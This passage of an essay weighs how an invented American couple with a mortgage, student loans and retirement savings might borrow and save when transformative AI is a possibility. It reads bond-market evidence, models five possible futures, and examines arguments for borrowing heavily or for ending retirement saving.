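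TIPS can't separate the first lender from the third, because a government that repudiated its ordinary bonds would probably repudiate its inflation-linked ones too. Congress could also cancel the inflation adjustment alone, as it cancelled gold clauses in 1933. Comparing a company's bonds with the government's gives some idea of the risk that the company will fail, but not of the chance that courts will stop enforcing debts altogether, since that would affect both.

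Even a correct estimate of *h* wouldn't show why lenders expected repayment to end, because a 2% yearly risk of extinction and a 2% yearly risk of repudiation would add about the same amount to the yield. In the model of Chow and colleagues, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% increases the thirty-year real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Prices are more useful for ruling out large near-term risks. If investors saw a 10% chance each year of losing everything, and otherwise expected what the first lender expects, they would demand about 17% interest. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) puts the yield on two-year government bonds at 4.86% in early December, so most of the money in that market evidently comes from people who expect to be repaid over the next two years. A risk of 1% a year would be much harder to detect because it would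 add only about one percentage point to yields, no more than the rise that Christensen and Rudebusch couldn't explain. Over a thirty-year mortgage, that annual risk would add up to a 26% chance that repayment ends early.

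## What a household with a mortgage, a student loan and a pension might do

A household can't learn from bond prices whether its debts will still be enforced after advanced AI arrives, but it has to decide how much to borrow and save. Suppose an American couple in their late thirties bought a $500,000 house in June 2026 with $100,000 down and a $400,000 thirty-year mortgage at a fixed 6.5%. The average rate in the first week of that month was 6.48%, according to Trading Economics' *US 30-Year Mortgage Rates Drop Slightly*. The couple pays $2,528 a month on the mortgage and another $358 a month on $50,000 of federal student loans, which run for twenty years at 6%. They have $100,000 in a retirement account and $15,000 in cash.

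The couple earns $8,500 a month after tax. They spend $2,886 on the two loans and $4,200 on living costs, including property tax and insurance. That leaves $1,414, and they put $600 of that into the retirement account. The couple and their figures are invented, and a real household would need advice on its own state's law.

They were lucky with their timing. The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026) reports that the average thirty-year rate fell to 5.98% just before the war with Iran began in February, reached 7.4% in mid-October and stood at 7.21% in early December. At 7.21%, the same loan would cost about $2,718 a month.

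### Five futures

In the first future, AI changes the economy slowly and the couple's pay rises by 3% a year. American hourly wages rose that much in the year to November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. A fixed loan payment still gets easier to meet in such a year.

In the second, AI brings a boom, the law stays as it is, and the couple's pay triples by 2036.

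In the third, the boom comes too late for them, because wider gains from AI don't reach people like them until 2034. One of them loses a job to AI in 2030, and the other has to accept lower pay. Once unemployment benefits run out, they have $4,000 a month. They cut their living costs to $3,300, but with loan payments they still need $6,186 a month.

The fourth future starts with the same loss of income, but the legislature lets people who have lost their jobs pause their mortgage payments for two years. Interest keeps accumulating, and the law doesn't cover student loans.

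In the fifth, courts, banks and employers all stop working, or nobody is left alive.

| Future | What they owe | What they can pay | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, in 2036 | $371,000 | Everything; the loans take 25% of their pay, down from 34% | Nothing |
| Boom with the law intact, in 2036 | $371,000 | Everything; the loans take 11% of their pay | Nothing |
| Lost earnings, in 2030 | $424,000 | Everything for seven months, until their cash runs out | Probably the house and the $120,000 they have put into it |
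| Statutory relief, in 2032 | $474,000 | The student loan and living costs | $53,000 in interest added to the mortgage |
| Collapse | Up to $424,000 on paper, depending on when it happens | Nothing that anyone would want | Their pay and savings, and possibly their lives |

The third future is the most damaging of the four in which the law survives. It would happen if the couple's income fell before help arrived, even if AI did nothing dramatic.

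There was little sign of job losses from AI in late 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and although employers cut 6,000 jobs, CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to inflation and high interest rates. But the unemployment rate would be a poor warning of such losses, because it leaves out people who give up looking for work, such as a translator who stops applying because the jobs no longer exist. The rate fell in November partly because the workforce shrank by about 178,000.

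### Would a singularity wipe out the mortgage?

Some people think a household that expects an AI upheaval should take on long debts. In *Advice request*, an old forum thread started by a first-time house buyer, one commenter recommended a thirty-year mortgage to anyone who sees a significant chance of a *singularity* within thirty years. A singularity is a runaway advance in technology that transforms the world. The commenter argued that it would either wipe out the debt, perhaps by killing everyone or making money worthless, or make the borrower so rich that repaying it "becomes trivial".

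After ten years of payments, the couple will still owe about $339,000 on the house. If there is a 5% chance that something cancels the mortgage at that point, their expected gain is 0.05 × $339,000, or about $17,000. A gain in 2036 is worth less than the same gain today, so the chance is now worth about $8,900, discounted at the mortgage's rate of 6.5%.

This has some value, but ordinary shopping around could be worth more. If the couple had found a loan at 6% instead of 6.5%, they would have saved $130 a month. Over the first ten years, those savings are worth about $11,500 today, and they don't depend on advanced AI arriving.

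The bigger flaw is that the couple already stand to benefit if mortgages are cancelled. If something cancels mortgages in 2036, it will cancel theirs whether or not they were careful for the previous ten years. So the argument is a reason for them to change their plans only if they would borrow more than they otherwise need.

Suppose they borrow an extra $100,000 at 6.5% and put it in ten-year government bonds, which yielded about 5.1% in early December. They use the bonds to cover the additional payments of $632 a month. After ten years, ignoring tax, they have about $67,700 left in bonds and owe $84,800 on the extra loan, so they are $17,100 worse off. If something cancels the debt but not the bonds, they are $67,700 better off. The two outcomes balance at a probability *p* where

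67,700 × *p* = 17,100 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 20%.

For the extra loan to be worthwhile, the household would need a 20% chance that the mortgage disappears while the government keeps paying its bonds. If a collapse wiped out both the mortgage and the bonds, the household would gain nothing from the loan unless it had already spent the money on something it enjoyed.

The other half of the argument, that the couple may become rich, is a real reason to borrow before a boom, even if they repay every cent. Every dollar they borrow in 2026 and leave unpaid grows to $1.91 by 2036. If they are three times as rich by then, a dollar might matter only a third as much to them, so repaying $1.91 would feel like repaying 64 cents. The argument reverses if their income halves, because they would then have to repay the $1.91 when they could least afford it.

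The forum argument allows for death, worthless money and great wealth, but not for several bad years before any of these. In the third future, house prices in the couple's area have fallen by 15% because many of their neighbours are in the same trouble. If they sold promptly for $425,000 and paid 6% in selling costs, they could clear the $380,000 mortgage and keep about $19,000. If they waited and the lender foreclosed, they would lose both the $100,000 down payment and the $20,000 of the loan they had repaid.

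That $120,000 is about seven times what the 5% chance of cancellation is worth before discounting. Relying on cancellation and keeping no cash would leave the couple worse off if it raised their chance of foreclosure by more than about 14 percentage points. Part of the $120,000 comes from the fall in house prices, and they might have recovered that part by staying until the boom. Foreclosure would also end their chance of cancellation, since they would no longer have the mortgage.

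A thirty-year loan can still be the right choice because it lets a household pay extra in good years and stop the extra payments when someone loses a job. In early December, the couple's payment on $400,000 would have been $3,484 a month on a fifteen-year loan at the average rate of 6.5%. A thirty-year loan at 7.21% would have required $767 less a month.

But this flexibility has become expensive. Another commenter in the thread, writing when interest rates were very low, calculated that a borrower who invested the monthly difference needed to earn only 2% to 3% a year to do better with the thirty-year loan. At December 2026 rates, the thirty-year borrower pays $767 a month less for the first fifteen years, then $2,718 a month for another fifteen, after the shorter loan would have been paid off. To do better with the thirty-year loan now, the borrower would have to earn about 8.5% a year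 on the investments.

### The terms that matter when income falls

A fixed rate protects the couple from a rise in interest rates, which could well accompany an AI boom if investors expect fast growth. If their loan instead had a variable rate that went from 6.5% to 8.5% after five years, their monthly payment would rise from $2,528 to about $3,015, possibly in the same year that one of them lost a job. The Federal Reserve had already raised its short-term rate in September 2026, and markets fully expected another increase in December, according to *Mortgage rates hold at 7.21% as Fed decision looms next week* (Once, 2026).

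If rates fall instead, the couple can refinance by taking out a cheaper loan to repay the old one. According to the thread, many people don't bother even when it would clearly save them money, and banks allow for this in their prices. A fixed-rate loan is therefore a better deal for someone who would refinance than for the average borrower.

The couple can't count on refinancing after losing a job, because a new lender will check their income and credit. Lenders have recently made almost no mortgages to people with credit scores below 620, and most have gone to people with scores above 760 (McBride 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*). If the couple want a cheaper loan, they should get it while both are working.

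They also need the right to repay early without a penalty, or a boom could leave them with money they can't use to clear the debt. Federal rules forbid such penalties on most new American home loans after the first three years. But they needn't hurry to use that right. If they put their $15,000 of savings into the mortgage, they would save 6.5% a year in interest on that amount, but next month's payment would normally still be $2,528. In the third future, they would miss that payment almost immediately.

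With $15,000 in cash, they can cover their monthly shortfall of $2,186 for about seven months, and with $37,000 for about seventeen. Neither sum would last from 2030 until the gains arrive in 2034, but seventeen months may be long enough for them to find other work or sell the house without rushing, or for a legislature to act. Most households have a much smaller reserve. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months of expenses set aside.

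If the lender forecloses, it may also be able to pursue the couple's other assets and income, depending on the state. Suppose unpaid interest and fees raise the debt to $400,000 and the sale brings in $360,000 after costs. In California, the lender usually can't collect the remaining $40,000 if the borrower took out the loan to buy their own home. In many other states, it can ask a court for a *deficiency judgment* and then go after wages and bank accounts.

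### Bankruptcy and student loans

Bankruptcy could clear that $40,000, but it would do less to save the house. Under Chapter 7, the usual form for people with little income, a court can end the couple's personal duty to repay the mortgage, but the lender can still take the house if they don't pay. Chapter 13 would let them catch up on missed payments over three to five years, but only if they have a steady income. Under either chapter, the judge generally can't reduce the mortgage on a family's main home to what the house is now worth.

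The retirement account is safer, because creditors generally can't take money in a workplace plan, even in bankruptcy, and individual retirement accounts are protected up to a limit of more than $1 million. A couple who emptied a $100,000 account to keep paying a mortgage they had no hope of paying off would be spending money that their creditors could probably never have taken. They would often owe income tax and a 10% penalty on the withdrawal too.

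Student loans are much harder to escape, because bankruptcy cancels them only if the borrower starts a separate proceeding and proves "undue hardship". To judge hardship, most courts ask whether repaying would leave the borrower without a minimal standard of living, whether this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and whether the borrower has made a good-faith effort to repay.

Permanent job loss might help someone pass this test, because it is evidence that the hardship will last. But the government would probably argue that the borrower could retrain, and a judge would then have to guess which jobs AI will leave for people, so few debtors should count on winning.

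The federal government also has powers that other creditors lack. It can take part of a defaulting borrower's wages without first suing, keep their tax refunds, and collect the debt no matter how old it is. But federal borrowers can apply for plans that link their payments to their income, so the couple might be able to cut their $358 monthly payment substantially in 2030. They would lose that option if they refinanced with a private lender for a slightly lower rate.

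Many people are already struggling with student loans. In the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student debt was more than 90 days late, while serious mortgage delinquencies were rare by historical standards (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*). The student debt figure was 9.4% a year earlier, though Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, adds that the rate at which loans newly became seriously late had almost halved.

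Derby attributes the stress to the return of payments after the government's pandemic pause. The same could happen in the fourth future, since a borrower may get used to spending the money before payments resume. Two years without payments would increase the couple's mortgage debt from $380,000 to $433,000. They would keep the house, but their payments would be higher than before unless the lender spread the extra debt over a longer term.

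### Borrowing without meaning to repay

It can be fraud to take the forum argument one step further and borrow as much as possible with no plan to repay, on the theory that nobody will be around to collect. A promise to repay is a lie if the borrower has already decided to break it, and knowingly lying to a bank on a mortgage application is a federal crime. Bankruptcy also offers less protection, because a lender can ask the court not to cancel debts that the borrower obtained by fraud.

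Borrowing money while expecting AI to cancel the loan isn't fraud in itself. A borrower may think there is a 50% chance that the world will end by 2030 and still intend to pay if it doesn't. Greg Colbourn, who took €10,000 in a bet on extinction, told the donor what he believed and promised to repay double if he was wrong.

Courts infer intent from what people do, because they can't observe it directly. A borrower would look bad if they took the maximum from five credit cards in a month, inflated their income on each application, and posted online that debts wouldn't matter after the singularity, and worse if they had never made a payment. The same post would prove very little if the borrower had paid on time for four years before losing a job.

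### Is it still worth saving for retirement?

In January 2026 Elon Musk said on a podcast that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because "it won't matter". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people. He thinks goods and services would become so abundant that everyone could have whatever they wanted, with or without savings. HousingWire quotes him as saying that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true".

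That condition is too weak, because AI could surpass all human intelligence without anyone sharing the abundance with the couple. Timing matters too. Musk expects white-collar jobs to go first. If the universal income arrives even three years after those jobs disappear, many people will need their savings more than at any other time in their lives.

The couple would also lose much more by wrongly stopping their saving than by wrongly continuing it. Suppose they save $600 a month for another twenty years and earn 4% a year above inflation. This adds about $220,000 to their retirement account, which would provide roughly $730 a month if they withdrew 4% a year. If Musk is right, they will have spent $600 a month less than they could have, but they will be very well off anyway. If he is wrong and they stopped saving because of him, they will have roughly $730 a month less in old age, when they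 can no longer do much about it.

An opinion article carried by ArcaMax responds to Musk by describing a future in which AI is useful but slow to raise productivity. The data centres don't earn back their cost, shares fall and take years to recover, and the government collects less tax to fund its promises to older people. The couple would clearly need savings in that case. The article concedes that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but says this possibility shouldn't determine how anyone plans for retirement.

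Some people let the prospect of advanced AI influence their pension saving. One forum essay is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. A less drastic rule is to reduce saving in proportion to the chance that transformative AI arrives before retirement, since it is wasteful to save for years in which money has no use. A couple who put this chance at 40% would save $360 a month instead of $600. But the rule should use the chance that AI makes savings useless, which is lower because AI could arrive without doing that. If the couple think they would still need savings in half of the futures with transformative AI, they would save $480 a month.

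People who worry about a "permanent underclass" give the opposite advice, to save as much as possible before AI permanently fixes everyone's relative wealth. On this view, spending money on a holiday in 2027 might leave the couple's descendants much poorer.

Suppose the couple put an extra $1,000 a month into shares for four years, a total of $48,000 before any returns. If shares then rise twentyfold, the $100,000 they already had becomes $2 million, and the extra $48,000 becomes $960,000. They would be comfortable with the $2 million alone, and the extra $960,000 wouldn't lift them into the elite, because someone who began with $1 billion would have $20 billion. And if those in power stopped respecting small investors' property, the couple would lose the extra shares along with the rest.

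So the underclass argument holds only in the rather narrow case where the law protects small shareholders, voters fail to get a share of the gains for everyone else, and an extra $48,000 makes a lasting difference. The third future is a better reason to save hard, because there the same $48,000, kept in cash, would cover the couple's shortfall for 22 months.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI*, a post of practical advice for people worried about the technology, recommends living a fairly normal life and avoiding drastic steps that can't be undone. He argues that saving for retirement, pursuing a career and having children keep their value across many possible futures, and that living normally is better for people's state of mind. *Rational retirement plans*, a forum post that sorts futures by whether savings would matter in them, also gives most weight to a sense of normality. This reason is personal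 but respectable, because people who give up on the distant future may find it hard to take the next few years seriously.

Mowshowitz's advice is weakest for people who may soon lose their jobs. For them, a normal life might include a mortgage that takes two salaries to pay for thirty years, and they may do better to buy a cheaper house or keep renting.

### Steps for most futures and steps for only one

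| Step | Where it helps | What it costs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed-rate mortgage that one salary could nearly cover | Slow change, lost earnings, statutory relief | A smaller house |
| Six months or more of expenses in cash | Lost earnings, statutory relief | Some of the gains on shares in a boom |
| Retirement saving in a broad index fund | Slow change, boom | Less to spend now |
| Keeping a federal student loan federal | Lost earnings | Perhaps a slightly higher rate |
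| Borrowing extra in the hope of cancellation | A law that cancels debts but spares the borrower's assets | Higher payments in every other future where the law survives |
| Ending all retirement saving | Abundance that reaches everyone, or extinction | A poorer old age |
| Putting everything into AI shares | A boom in which those companies win and the law protects their owners | Heavy losses if AI disappoints |

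The first four steps cost the couple a modest amount if they guess wrong, and they can adjust most of them later. For example, they can refinance a fixed loan if rates fall, and spend cash they don't end up needing. The last three steps help only if a particular future arrives, and the couple might wait many years to learn that it hasn't.

An employer's contribution can make retirement saving worthwhile even for someone who expects to need the money soon. If an employer adds $50 to every $100 a worker saves, each $100 immediately becomes $150. A 10% penalty for early withdrawal would leave $135 before income tax, provided the worker has stayed long enough to keep the employer's share.

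After saving $600 a month for retirement, the couple have $814 a month left. If they put all of it into cash from December 2026, they would have about $37,000, or six months of their reduced expenses, by early 2029. In the third future, they lose the first of their jobs roughly a year later.
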